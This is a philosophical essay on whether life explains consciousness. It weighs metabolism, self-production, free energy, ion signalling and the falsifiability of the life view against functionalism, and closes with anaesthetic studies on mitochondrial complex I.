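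She cannot appeal to the machines' unfamiliar materials alone, because the aliens' materials are unfamiliar too. Appealing to electrical rhythms may not help, because some machines might have them. She could reply, as she might about Schwitzgebel's robot, that the aliens' cells produce themselves from raw matter and the machines' parts do not. But then she has to explain why that difference matters to experience when the difference between our amino acids and the aliens' does not.

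## Which living process is supposed to matter

A life-mind theorist who thinks the aliens are conscious and the machines are not has to name a process that the aliens carry out and the machines don't. Life-mind theorists and their allies have proposed at least six: metabolism, autopoiesis, body regulation, free energy minimization, the electrochemical signalling of neurons, and a kind of computation that cannot be separated from the material that carries it out.

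A process can support the claim that life explains consciousness only if it is part of being alive and accounts for some difference between what has experiences and what has none. Christian de Weerd, who surveyed the literature for the research organization Rethink Priorities, agrees with Kleiner that it seems a system could have many of the properties that biological naturalists cite without being alive. Some biological naturalists can accept this, because they claim only that the laws of nature make some biological property necessary for consciousness. De Weerd notes that they therefore need not argue that being alive is necessary.

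### Metabolism

Every living cell metabolizes, so metabolism is one of the broadest candidates. The liver is the hardest case for this view because it uses nearly as much energy per kilogram as the brain but feels nothing. The brain uses less energy in deep sleep, but probably because its neurons send fewer signals. Anyone who thinks metabolism explains consciousness therefore has to explain what is special about metabolism in brains.

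Godfrey-Smith gives the most careful answer, and he starts well below the level of the brain, with metabolism. He argues that metabolism is not a pattern that could run on just any hardware. Following the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann, he says that molecular devices can run by themselves only at the nanometre scale, where heat keeps everything moving and chemical, electrical and mechanical energy easily turn into one another. He also doubts that life began with a few simple reactions. Because real chemicals have many side reactions, he thinks life more likely began as a complicated, disorderly mixture that became orderly. In his view, life could hardly have arisen among objects the size of ordinary machines, though living things might build large machines that maintain themselves in some other way.

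Godfrey-Smith then connects metabolism with the mind through what he calls proto-cognition, which includes sensing events and responding in ways that help keep the system alive. As far as he knew when he wrote, every bacterium whose genome biologists had sequenced had at least one gene for this kind of response. Even *Carsonella*, which lives inside sap-sucking insects and has only 182 genes, has one. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it does not maintain a metabolism or control its own boundary. He concludes that a bacterium has a point of view in a richer sense than a camera does, and is a subject in a minimal sense.

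Godfrey-Smith takes biopsychism seriously but does not conclude that bacteria have experiences. He prefers the view that experience requires richer sensing and action, which animals achieved with nervous systems. Cells in plants and sponges also affect one another's electrical state, but neurons have long projections that let one cell quickly affect a particular distant cell without affecting all the cells in between. He thinks experience may have been present by the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, when animals with eyes, legs and claws started to hunt one another. He thinks it probably came in degrees from then on.

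Many neuroscientists would put the origin of experience later, because so much human perception is unconscious. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale found evidence that one visual pathway in the brain guides the hand towards an object while another produces the experience of seeing it. If people can reach for things without relying on visual experience, perhaps trilobites did everything without any experience. Godfrey-Smith replies that the abilities that evolved later may have transformed an older kind of experience without creating it. He cites sudden pain, thirst and shortage of breath, which interrupt our thoughts and do not seem to need an elaborate model of the world. This is possible, but everyone who has reported such pain also had the later abilities, so human pain cannot show that the older kind of experience ever existed without them.

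Godfrey-Smith grants that a robot could really learn and perceive, but thinks it would not do so the way a living brain does. For example, living tissue changes with use. A neuron that receives the same stimulus several times responds a little differently each time, and an animal's learning can build on these changes. Engineers design computer parts to change as little as possible through use, because customers want reliable machines. He infers that we have no reason to expect the usual candidates for conscious AI to have experiences relevantly like ours.

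In this argument, metabolism separates organisms, including bacteria, from cameras. On the usual view, though, experience goes with the nervous systems that separate animals from bacteria. Godfrey-Smith could answer that experience needs both metabolism and a nervous system, and he says that an artificial mind like ours would have to include "living activity". But his essay on brain rhythms emphasizes electrical waves more than the chemistry that powers them, and there he allows that a suitable machine might not be fully alive. So as he narrows the candidate from cells to brains, he loosens the requirement that a conscious thing be alive.

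### Self-production and body regulation

Autopoiesis, or self-production, is the candidate most clearly tied to life, and Thompson and Seth both consider it necessary for consciousness. It is also the hardest to deny to bacteria, because a single cell is the standard example of it. Animals whose brains made very little new protein for several hours stayed awake and could still learn, so experience doesn't seem to closely follow the rate of self-production.

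Defenders of the view that being alive explains consciousness have narrowed it in two ways. Some add a condition, such as the integration of many signals, and this added condition is then what distinguishes dogs from bacteria. Others look for self-sustaining activity in the nervous system, as when a habit leads to behaviour that strengthens the habit. Such activity resembles autopoiesis, but its definition does not require the system to make its own parts.

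Seth, Solms and Damasio all connect feeling with body regulation. This explains more about experience than the other candidates do, since hunger and breathlessness are plainly about the body's needs. It has the most trouble explaining why people under anaesthesia feel nothing while their bodies still regulate a great deal, and why the visual cortex matters to experience though it regulates almost nothing. Seth narrows the proposal to regulation that the brain carries out by prediction, and Solms narrows it to needs that an animal can meet only by acting. Both versions exclude the liver's regulation. But a robot might satisfy either version, so neither requires a living thing unless the theorist adds that the regulated body must be alive.

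### Free energy and the pendulum

Seth uses the free energy principle to connect how a cell maintains itself with a person's conscious experience. This supports his view only if the principle distinguishes living things from everything else, and several philosophers doubt that it does.

The principle describes systems that tend to remain in, or return to, a limited range of states. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pendulum in a draughty room spends 90% of its time within one degree of the vertical and 1% of its time more than five degrees away. The surprisal of being near the vertical is −ln 0.90, about 0.1, and that of being more than five degrees away is −ln 0.01, about 4.6. When a draught pushes the pendulum more than five degrees aside, swinging back to rest lowers its surprisal from 4.6 to 0.1, just as moving into deeper shade lowered the dog's.

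Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, accept that the free energy principle covers pendulums and Watt governors, the spinning devices that keep a steam engine's speed steady. They think this generality is an advantage because it lets scientists distinguish different kinds of system within one framework. A system that does only "mere" active inference, such as a pendulum, can be described as if it were estimating the causes of what happens to it, but it can't change its relation to its surroundings. A system that does "adaptive" active inference, such as a bacterium that swims towards sugar, chooses actions according to the free energy it can expect in the future.

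This narrowing excludes pendulums but not machines. As an example of adaptive active inference, Kiverstein and colleagues describe a computer simulation by Alexander Tschantz and others, in which a simulated bacterium learned to find food by minimizing expected free energy. Kiverstein and colleagues want to help engineers build artificial agents, so restricting adaptive active inference to living things would defeat their purpose.

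Kiverstein and colleagues discuss critics who doubt that the free energy principle describes organisms well. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argue that its mathematics applies only where a system and its surroundings affect each other symmetrically, whereas an animal controls the exchange in a way that its surroundings do not. Others object that organisms don't keep returning to a fixed set of states, since a caterpillar, for example, becomes a butterfly. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems hover near several stable patterns without settling into any of them, and that the principle might apply to these. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the models that would show this.

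The philosopher Kathryn Nave draws a harsher conclusion in *Every body's gotta eat* (2022). She begins with the control centre of Britain's National Grid, near Reading. The centre monitors millions of sensors to keep the voltage of the transmission network steady at 400 kilovolts. It also predicts changes in demand, and can have a power station in Wales release water from a mountain reservoir before people make their morning coffee. The centre depends on its own success because it runs on electricity, and if it failed, its backup generators would keep it going only for a while.

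By the standards of the free energy principle, the control centre is a good predictor that keeps itself within viable limits. Nave thinks it still differs importantly from a bacterium. If the power fails, the centre's copper wires and silicon chips stay as they are, and it can start again when the power returns. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane fall apart unless the cell's activity keeps replacing them, and that activity depends on the enzymes and membrane. The principle describes only how steadily a system behaves, so it does not capture this difference. She says its supporters must either treat talk of goals as a useful fiction or attribute goals to pendulums.

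Nave uses an idea from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio to describe what organisms have and control centres lack. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as a blood vessel channels blood. An organism's constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. The heart needs the vessels that supply it, and the vessels need the blood that the heart pumps. Nave argues that only systems organized this way can have their own existence as the goal of their activity.

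Her account gives better grounds than the free energy principle does for distinguishing life from everything else. Her criterion intentionally includes bacteria, because her subject is what it takes to have goals of one's own. But having goals in this sense may not involve feeling anything, as Thompson's doubts about sentient cells show.

The philosopher Wanja Wiese uses the principle to draw the line elsewhere. In a 2024 article on artificial consciousness, he argues that self-organizing systems, including organisms, share several properties that conventional computers lack. One is how their parts affect one another. When a conventional computer simulates a group of neurons, the memory locations that represent the neurons do not act on one another directly. Instead, a processor reads a value, does a calculation and writes the result back. Wiese thinks this difference could separate a system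 that merely simulates consciousness from one that has it. But he adds that engineers could give artificial systems the properties he describes, so his criterion excludes conventional computers without requiring a system to be alive.

### Signals made of ions

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block asks whether it matters how a brain carries out its computations, a question that most scientific theories of consciousness pass over. He distinguishes a computation's role, the pattern of what causes what, from its realizer, whatever carries out that pattern. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he gave the example of addition, which an electronic circuit, a set of relays or a train of gears can perform.

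Block suggests that consciousness may need a particular kind of realizer, which he calls subcomputational because it lies below the level at which the computation is described. The most obvious candidate is electrochemical signalling, since a computer could reproduce the pattern of a brain's firing without moving ions or releasing chemical messengers.

Seth compares consciousness to digestion, and Block suggests that it may be like freezing, which a computer can simulate without anything turning solid. Reasoning is different, since a machine that carries out the right computations arguably does reason. Carroll objected that a person inside a simulated rainstorm would say that she was getting wet. Block replied that his point concerns what a real machine does when it implements a computation, and that nobody knows whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning.

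The choice affects which beings seem likely to be conscious. A sophisticated AI system is a better candidate than a simple animal if roles matter most, but the animal is the better candidate if realizers do, because its neurons work as ours do. Block thinks these two ways of judging are in tension and doesn't claim to have resolved the tension. He told Carroll that he regards a biological requirement as "equally plausible" and has no really strong evidence for it. De Weerd likewise describes Block's reasons as tentative.

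The cerebellum is the hardest case for this proposal. Its tens of billions of neurons signal with ions and chemical messengers, yet people born without a cerebellum are conscious. The Venus flytrap is also a problem because it uses action potentials to close its trap. A defender can exclude the flytrap by requiring synapses, but the cerebellum has an enormous number of them. To exclude the cerebellum as well, the defender would have to appeal to how neurons are wired, which is a matter of the role they play.

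Electrochemical signalling can also continue without much of the rest of life. In the early 1960s, the physiologists Peter Baker, Alan Hodgkin and Trevor Shaw squeezed most of the contents out of a squid's giant nerve fibre, refilled it with a salt solution, and found that it could keep conducting impulses for hours. The membrane and its ion channels came from a living cell, but almost none of that cell's metabolism remained. This result doesn't conflict with Block's view, because he does not claim that a conscious thing must be alive. He told Carroll that he cares about the mechanism and not the material, and that neurons might work with other ions or even in some form of silicon. He said that Seth, by contrast, thinks the material is what matters, although *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* attributes to Seth a more permissive "substrate flexibility".

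Some functionalists say that the flow of ions may be a computation at a finer scale. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block answers that anyone who keeps looking at smaller scales will eventually reach something that is not a computation, unless the physical world is ultimately made of information. That seems right, but it is as true of a laptop as of a brain, so Block also needs the claim that consciousness depends on the level below computation.

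Block's best example of progress on how things look to us does not help him here. Marisa Carrasco and her colleagues found that paying attention to an object makes it look slightly bigger. Each neuron in the early visual areas responds to a small patch of the scene. When a person attends to one spot, the patches of nearby neurons shift towards it, so more neurons cover that spot. This explains a feature of experience in terms of which neurons respond to what. Ions have no role in the explanation, and a functionalist could accept all of it. SelfAwarePatterns credits Block with looking for specific mechanisms, but takes the difficulty of the search as a reason to doubt that they exist.

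### Computation that stays in its material

In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, Milinković and Aru think that the brain computes, but in a way that conventional computers don't. They call this view biological computationalism and present it as a position between the two camps that dominate the field. *From Maps to Metabolism* and the other enactive works would reject the name, since they deny that organisms compute in any important sense.

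*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* describes three features of biological computation. First, it is hybrid, meaning that continuous changes and discrete events influence each other. For example, the voltage along a neuron's branches varies smoothly until it triggers an all-or-nothing spike, which then changes the voltage in other cells. Second, it involves every scale at once, within a limited supply of energy, whereas a programmer can understand a program without knowing about transistors. Third, activity and structure shape each other. A signal that passes through a synapse can strengthen it, which changes the effect of the next signal.

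Milinković and Aru link these features to consciousness on the grounds that experience is unified, varied, continuous over time and sensitive to context. The resemblance is suggestive, but it does not settle whether these features produce experience, because a system can function in a unified or context-sensitive way without experiencing anything. The NESS (2025), a sceptics' organization, accepts that a brain's hardware and its algorithm are the same thing, but says the energy supply may be incidental to consciousness, since an artificial system might face some other physical limit or none at all.

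The cerebellum is a problem for this proposal too. Its neurons combine smooth voltages with spikes, depend on events at every scale, and change their connections as an animal learns to move. The neurons of someone in dreamless sleep also have these features, at least to some extent. Milinković and Aru could require the computation to be unified across the whole cortex, but this would again be a condition on how the neurons are connected. They also leave open the possibility that engineers could build machines with all three features. Their objection applies to today's digital systems, whose programs run in discrete steps and do not depend on particular hardware.

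The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano proposes a simpler, related view. He argues that consciousness, like life, unfolds in continuous time, and that a digital computer can't support it because one can pause the computer for a week without affecting the calculation. This may be a reason to doubt digital consciousness, but it doesn't single out living things, since rivers and pendulums also run in continuous time, and Buonomano allows that artificial systems could too.

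### Candidates against cases

The table shows whether each process, in its broad form, occurs in six of the cases. The top row gives the usual view of whether there is any experience in each case. If one process explained consciousness by itself, its row would match the top row.

| | Bacterium | Liver | Person in dreamless sleep | Cerebellum | Awake patient on ECMO | Self-repairing robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
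| **Experience** | No | No | No | Contributes little | Yes | Disputed |
| **Metabolism** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Autopoiesis** | Yes | Yes, in its cells | Yes | Yes, in its cells | Yes, with help | Only on a loose definition |
| **Body regulation** | Yes, of one cell | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes, with help | Yes |
| **Minimizing free energy** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Electrochemical signalling** | Membrane voltage only | Membrane voltage only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
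| **Biological computation** | Arguably | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No process in the table matches the pattern of consciousness in the top row. The processes that define life occur in the bacterium and the liver. Electrochemical signalling comes closest because it is largely absent from both, but it continues in the sleeper and the cerebellum. Lane's membrane potential would match less well, since every living cell in the table has one.

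The narrower versions exclude these cases better, but they do so by describing nervous systems. Godfrey-Smith appeals to fast, targeted signals and brain rhythms, Seth to a brain's predictions, and a defender of Block would have to mention wiring. When a theorist narrows the candidate process but stays closer to life, as Nave does, the bacterium qualifies again.

Part of this pattern is inevitable, since whatever distinguishes a dog from a bacterium can't be something that all living things share. The distinguishing process could still be a living one, just as photosynthesis is a living process that occurs in only some organisms. The important question is whether the process could continue without the rest of what makes the organism alive. Photosynthesis can continue for a while in chloroplasts that biochemists have removed from the leaf and put in a test tube. The squid's nerve fibre shows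 that at least the basic signals of a nervous system can also continue without the rest of the living organism.

The more clearly theorists explain why their candidate matters, the easier it tends to be to see what could replace it. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, for example, thinks consciousness requires warm blood. According to de Weerd, Humphrey's reason is that warmth makes nerve cells conduct faster and recover sooner, and keeps their speed stable, which allows the feedback loops that Humphrey thinks produce sentience. De Weerd objects that if speed and stability are what count, a machine might achieve them without being warm-blooded.

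A life-mind theorist can respond by treating life as a kind of functional organization. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which Seth co-wrote, arranges theories of consciousness by the level of description they consider critical. The levels are behaviour, computation, a system's internal causal structure, the organization of the organism, and the organism together with its environment. The framework treats a requirement for a particular material as a limit on what could realize these levels, not as a separate level. The theorist can therefore say that consciousness depends on organization at the level of the organism and that, in practice, only living matter can achieve it. This is a respectable position, but it explains experience by the organization and uses life to explain why that organization is hard to find elsewhere.

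### Several processes together

The best answer to the table is that several processes may be necessary together, so no single one has to match the top row. Seeds need water, warmth and oxygen to sprout. Many wet seeds and many warm seeds do not sprout, but that does not make water or warmth irrelevant. In the same way, consciousness might require a system that metabolizes, regulates a body and signals electrochemically. The bacterium and the liver lack the signalling, and the robot lacks the metabolism.

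Work by Godfrey-Smith, and by Milinković and Aru, suggests a stronger form of this answer. The processes may depend on one another too closely to count as separate ingredients. The pumps that let a neuron fire run on the products of its metabolism. Firing changes the neuron's structure, and some spikes may protect the cell from a surplus of energy. If the processes are this interdependent, the list of six candidates may reflect how philosophers divide up the brain more than how the brain works, and it would be unreasonable to reject the candidates one by one.

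The reply is right about the logic, and it answers the counterexamples of the bacterium, the liver and the robot. But it doesn't explain why consciousness stops in dreamless sleep. A person in dreamless sleep metabolizes, produces herself, regulates her body and sends electrochemical signals, yet on the usual view she has no experience. The combination therefore has to include something about the pattern of the signals, which is the sort of thing functionalists cite. Life might still explain a difference in consciousness between an animal and a machine with the same pattern. McClelland complains that adding a biological requirement to a functional theory in this way only lengthens the list of hypotheses that existing evidence can't decide between. Six candidates allow 63 combinations, counting each candidate by itself, and the awake patient meets every one of them.

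Life-mind theorists can also ask for patience. De Weerd describes biological naturalism as a research programme in its infancy, and he quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who says that work to "winnow down the list" of biological candidates has barely begun. Functionalists haven't agreed on a single process either. Some favour the sharing of information across the brain, and others a system's monitoring of its own states. Scientists sometimes know that something matters long before they know why. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave oranges and lemons to two sailors with scurvy, who recovered faster than the ten he gave other remedies, but nobody isolated vitamin C until about 1930.

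Lind, however, could compare sailors who had the same illness and much the same diet, only some of whom got fruit. The life-mind theorist has no such comparison, so she can't yet say that she knows life matters and is merely looking for the ingredient. Until she names the ingredient, she is claiming only that something about living brains explains consciousness. A functionalist believes that too, since he thinks that something is how their parts are organized.

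## Whether the claim can be tested

Some critics say the claim that life explains consciousness is unscientific because nobody could ever show it to be false. This objection covers three different complaints, and each also bears on functionalism.

### Three complaints under one name

One objection is that no observation could show that a non-living thing is conscious. Suppose engineers build a machine that describes its pains in detail and avoids whatever causes them. A biological naturalist can say that it only behaves as if it felt pain. A conscious machine would refute her view, but she can give the same reply about any machine.

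Functionalists are in the same position. A single thing with the right organization and no experience would refute their view, but it would talk and act just as a conscious person does, so they would never have to admit that they had found one.

Critics also complain that defenders of the life view can always add a condition that a new counterexample lacks. When critics mention bacteria, defenders add that signals must be integrated, and when engineers build robots that integrate signals, defenders add self-production. Kleiner calls this a "gap-filling strategy". Functionalists do it too. Block's machine with a recorded "ouch" fits a simple functional definition of pain, but functionalists can exclude it by requiring a more detailed organization.

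Adding a condition is not always a fault. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a research programme by whether its supporters' revisions led them to new facts. Astronomers explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. A life-mind theorist who adds a condition should likewise predict which unstudied animals or patients will turn out to be conscious. If she can't, the complaint is fair, as it would be against a functionalist in the same position.

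The remaining objection is that every known system with the organization of a waking animal brain is alive. Functionalists need evidence from a nonliving system with that organization as much as their opponents do. Engineers might build one someday, but the two camps would then disagree about whether it was conscious.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* combines evidence about a system with a person's prior confidence in each kind of theory. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, and it depends as much on the choice of theory as on the interpretation of the evidence. The paper presents these figures as a test of how sensitive the method is to its assumptions, not as an estimate.

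### Same reports, different insides

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that nearly every theory of consciousness has a problem of this sort. To test a theory, researchers use it to predict a person's experience from data about her brain, then compare that prediction with the experience they infer from what she says or does. If they predict that she is seeing a cat and she reports a dog, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

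Suppose researchers replace the system they are testing with one that gives the same reports but works differently inside. Kleiner and Hoel's example comes from earlier critics of integrated information theory. Some artificial neural networks contain loops, so signals return to units they have already passed through. A mathematician can "unfold" such a network into one without loops that gives the same outputs. According to integrated information theory, the network with loops has some consciousness and the unfolded one has none.

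| System | What it reports | Experience inferred from the report | Experience predicted from the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with loops | "Red" | Red | Red |
| Unfolded network | "Red" | Red | None |

Kleiner and Hoel write inf(o) for the experience that researchers infer from a set of data o, and pred(o) for the set of experiences that the theory allows. A mismatch occurs when

inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

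that is, when the inferred experience is not among the allowed ones. The two networks give the same reports, so inf(o) is the same for both. But the theory allows no experience for one network that it also allows for the other, so the inferred experience can match the theory for at most one of them. Kleiner and Hoel call this the substitution argument. They prove that if the internal data can vary freely while the reports stay the same, a substitute of this kind exists for every possible report. Then either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

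A theorist can avoid this by letting the reports determine the prediction, as a behaviourist does when he says that being conscious is behaving as if conscious. His predictions then always match the reports, so no experiment could count against his theory. Kleiner and Hoel regard this as a damaging kind of unfalsifiability.

Researchers in other sciences avoid the dilemma because they have separate access to what they want to explain. A physicist who thinks temperature depends on the motion of molecules can measure the motion and then check the temperature with a thermometer. No instrument measures experience in this way, and a person's reports don't provide separate access because they come from the same physical system as the brain data.

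The substitution argument applies to the life view, because a biological naturalist bases her predictions partly on internal facts such as metabolism, and a machine that gave a person's reports without metabolizing would be a substitute. But it applies to most functionalists too. Hoel (2025) points out in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that different programs can do the same job, as when two methods of sorting a list give the same result. For any job that a computer can do, there is a shortest program that does it. If a functionalist predicts different experiences for the original program and the shortest one, he faces a mismatch. If he always predicts the same experience for both, his theory depends only on the job, which makes him a behaviourist.

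*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) argues that substitutes do not exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Hoel answers defences of this kind by arguing that if a theory's predictions must always change along with the outputs, nothing could refute the theory. He instead ties consciousness to continual learning, which people do but language models do not after release. This would not make life necessary for consciousness, since he accepts that a machine might also learn continually.

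A life-mind theorist may refuse to count a machine's reports as evidence. Kleiner and Hoel consider a stricter version, on which only human reports count. They object that if a theory implied that an octopus felt no pain, scientists would have to ignore any behaviour suggesting that it did. The theorist can meet this objection by accepting evidence from all animals, but she then assumes that behaviour is good evidence of experience only in living things, which her opponents deny. A functionalist who ignores the reports of a giant table of stored answers also relies on his own view of what consciousness requires.

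*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that scientists can agree that a theory is false only if they have first settled on a way of inferring experience. The two camps agree on how to do this for healthy adults who can describe what they feel. Experiments on such people can therefore test particular claims about living processes, even if no experiment on a machine could settle the larger dispute.

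### The comparison with vitalism

Many critics compare the life view to vitalism, the old doctrine that living things need a special principle beyond physics and chemistry. In 1891 the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the cells of a two-cell sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. He thought no machine could do this, since half a machine does not rebuild itself into a whole one. He later attributed the development of embryos to a non-physical factor he called entelechy. But entelechy did little more than name the ability he wanted to explain. Critics think people who say animals feel because they are alive make the same mistake.

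The comparison to vitalism is unfair to theorists who name a mechanism. Seth rejects what he calls "neo-vitalistic magic", and metabolism and body regulation are ordinary physical processes that scientists can measure. The comparison is fair when a theorist insists that machines lack the feature of life that matters but cannot say what that feature is.

Seth draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. The mystery of what makes matter alive faded as biologists got better at explaining, predicting and controlling what living things do, though they never found a single answer to it. He expects the mystery of consciousness to fade too, as scientists connect features of experience with the mechanisms beneath them.

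Seth admits that the analogy with vitalism is imperfect. Chalmers objects that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could *do* certain things, such as develop or reproduce, so the doubt ended once biologists showed how the mechanisms did them. Even if we explained everything a brain does, we could still ask why any of it feels like something. Seth could reply that this question may stop seeming puzzling once the explanations are good enough, but nobody knows whether it will.

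The history of vitalism also suggests a difficulty for the life view. Biologists defeated vitalism by explaining organisms in terms of enzymes, genes and membranes instead of "life". If the study of consciousness goes the same way, it will eventually explain consciousness by particular mechanisms, and whether only living things can have those mechanisms will be a separate question.

### Why feelings are good or bad

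Seth's link between body regulation and valence, the good or bad feel of emotions, is the most promising under his "explain, predict and control" standard.

Regulation gives a reasonable explanation of valence. A brain that regulates the body has to register whether a variable such as temperature is moving towards its safe range or away from it, and feelings are correspondingly pleasant or unpleasant.

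The link also supports predictions. If valence depends on the body's needs, the same stimulus should feel good in one bodily state and bad in another. Around 1970 the physiologist Michel Cabanac tested this by having people sit in a warm or cold bath and dip a hand in water of various temperatures. Cold water on the hand felt pleasant to overheated people and unpleasant to chilled people. However, people don't feel some threats to the body. Carbon monoxide can kill without causing shortness of breath, because the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide. Feelings therefore depend on what the nervous system registers about the body, which may differ from the body's actual condition. Seth can accept this, since he ties emotions to the brain's best guesses.

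An experimenter can control how pleasant cold water feels by warming the person first. But doctors can also change valence without changing the body's needs. Patients given morphine sometimes say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, although the injury is as bad as before.

So the link between *regulation* and the character of feelings passes much of Seth's test. It doesn't yet connect *life* with feeling, because everyone in these experiments was alive. Like Seth's account of emotion, it also doesn't explain why there is any experience at all. To support the life view, a theorist needs to change a process distinctive of living things and find that consciousness itself changes.

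### Anaesthetics and mitochondria

Seth reports Nick Lane's view that mitochondria help to generate conscious states in complex animals. Mitochondrial metabolism produces strong electromagnetic fields, which may influence how neurons fire. Lane also claims that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate these fields, which would mean that anaesthetists already control consciousness through metabolism.

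The relevant part of the mitochondrion is complex I, a large protein assembly in the chain that carries electrons to oxygen. This chain drives ATP production, as it does in a respiring bacterium.

Some anaesthetics do act on complex I. Fedorov, Lehto and Klein (2022), in *Inhibition of mitochondrial respiration by general anesthetic drugs*, tested mitochondria freshly taken from mouse brains. Three volatile anaesthetics, which patients inhale as vapour, inhibited complex I at clinical concentrations. Isoflurane and halothane did so more than sevoflurane. Propofol inhibited complex I only at about twice the clinical concentration, and ketamine had no effect on respiration.

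Animals with a defective complex I are also unusually sensitive to volatile anaesthetics. *Subcomplex Iλ Specifically Controls Integrated Mitochondrial Functions in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Falk, Rosenjack and colleagues, 2009) reports that 3.2% halothane immobilized half of a group of normal roundworms. Only 1.1% was needed for a mutant strain called *gas-1*, whose complex I supported 31% of the normal rate of respiration.

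Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4*, found a similar effect in mice that lack one of the proteins in complex I. They tested the mice at about three and a half weeks of age, when they still behaved normally, though most die within the next month. The table gives the concentration or dose at which about half the mice stopped responding.

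| Drug | Test | Normal mice | Mice with defective complex I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoflurane | Reacting to a clamp on the tail | 1.23% | 0.44% |
| Halothane | Reacting to a clamp on the tail | 1.28% | 0.52% |
| Propofol | Turning over when placed on the back | 67 mg/kg | 38 mg/kg |
| Ketamine | Turning over when placed on the back | 69 mg/kg | 106 mg/kg |

Quintana and colleagues call these the largest changes in anaesthetic sensitivity yet recorded in a mammal. The mice needed more ketamine than usual, which suggests that their brains were not simply easy to shut down with any drug. In a small earlier study, children with defects in complex I were also unusually sensitive to sevoflurane, while children with defects elsewhere in the chain were not. Borchardt, Scharenbrock and colleagues (2023) report the same kind of sensitivity in fruit flies in *Mutations in Complex I of the Mitochondrial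 Electron-Transport Chain*.

The pattern fits Lane's view in one respect, since ketamine does not affect mitochondria and people tend to dream under it. But propofol removes experience at doses that hardly affect complex I directly, so blocking complex I cannot be the only way to make someone unconscious.

### Why the result does not settle the matter

These experiments measured movement, not experience. Falk and colleagues recorded whether worms moved, and nobody knows whether worms have any experience to lose. A mouse's reaction to a tail clamp depends largely on its spinal cord. Its ability to turn over is a better sign of consciousness, and researchers often treat the loss of that ability as a stand-in for unconsciousness.

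The mice also had a defective complex I before they received any drug, yet they were awake and behaved normally. If consciousness depended directly on how well complex I works, they should have been less conscious than other mice from the start. Their defect made them easier to anaesthetize, as one would expect if it had used up a margin of safety.

Quintana and colleagues offer two explanations. Anaesthetics may act directly on complex I and cut the supply of ATP. Or they may act mainly on ion channels, as most researchers suppose, and quickly silence certain neurons that are already close to their limit because of a poor energy supply. On either explanation, a functionalist can say that consciousness stops because neurons can no longer signal properly, which would make metabolism an enabling condition.

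Other findings show a looser relation between respiration and sensitivity to anesthetics. When Falk and colleagues reduced the activity of 28 genes for complex I one at a time, lower respiration correlated only moderately with greater sensitivity (0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match). One strain had 48% of normal respiration and almost normal sensitivity, while another had 69% and was harder to immobilize than normal worms. The effect is also not limited to mitochondria. *The sodium leak channel, NALCN, in health and disease* reports that worms with certain mutations affecting a sodium channel are also two to three times as sensitive to halothane. In the mice, some of the effect may be indirect, since *Leukocytes mediate disease pathogenesis in the Ndufs4(KO) mouse model of Leigh syndrome* reports that a drug that acts on immune cells modestly reduced the animals' sensitivity to isoflurane.

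A later experiment comes closer to showing how mitochondria matter. Ramadasan-Nair, Hui and colleagues (2017), in *Regional knockdown of NDUFS4 implicates a thalamocortical circuit mediating anesthetic sensitivity*, used a virus to remove the same protein from small areas of otherwise normal brains, after the mice had largely finished developing. They compared each group with mice given an inactive virus.

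| Area without the protein | Isoflurane needed to stop mice turning over | Comparison mice |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the parietal cortex | 0.71% | 0.95% |
| Central thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex | 0.80% | 1.0% |
| Vestibular nucleus, a brainstem area involved in balance | 1.00% | 1.1% (not a significant difference) |

Ramadasan-Nair and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that volatile anaesthetics inhibit complex I, and that the fall in metabolism in these regions produces the anaesthetized state. This is a step towards Seth's standard, because the researchers changed a living process and anaesthesia changed with it. But the same defect made no clear difference to this test in the vestibular nucleus, although it mattered in the cortex and thalamus. Isoflurane also weakened signals between neurons more in slices of this part of the cortex from mice with the defect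 than in slices from normal mice. The researchers conclude that the drugs disrupt a circuit between the thalamus and the cortex. A functionalist would expect this, since consciousness could depend on the circuit's signalling, with the mitochondria only supplying its power.

### An experiment that could separate them

To find out whether mitochondria do more than supply energy, researchers would have to vary them separately from signalling. Propofol doesn't do this, because it reduces signalling and the brain's energy use together.

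A better experiment would block complex I in volunteers' brains while supplying the neurons with ATP by some other route, though nobody can do this safely at present. If the volunteers stayed awake and described ordinary experiences, their mitochondria would have mattered only as a source of energy. If their neurons kept signalling as they do in waking life but the volunteers later reported having experienced nothing, Lane's proposal would have strong support.

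However, the substitution argument limits what even this experiment could show. If every signal in the brain stayed the same, including those that control speech and form memories, the volunteers would describe ordinary experiences whether or not they had any. A blank report would mean that some signals had changed.

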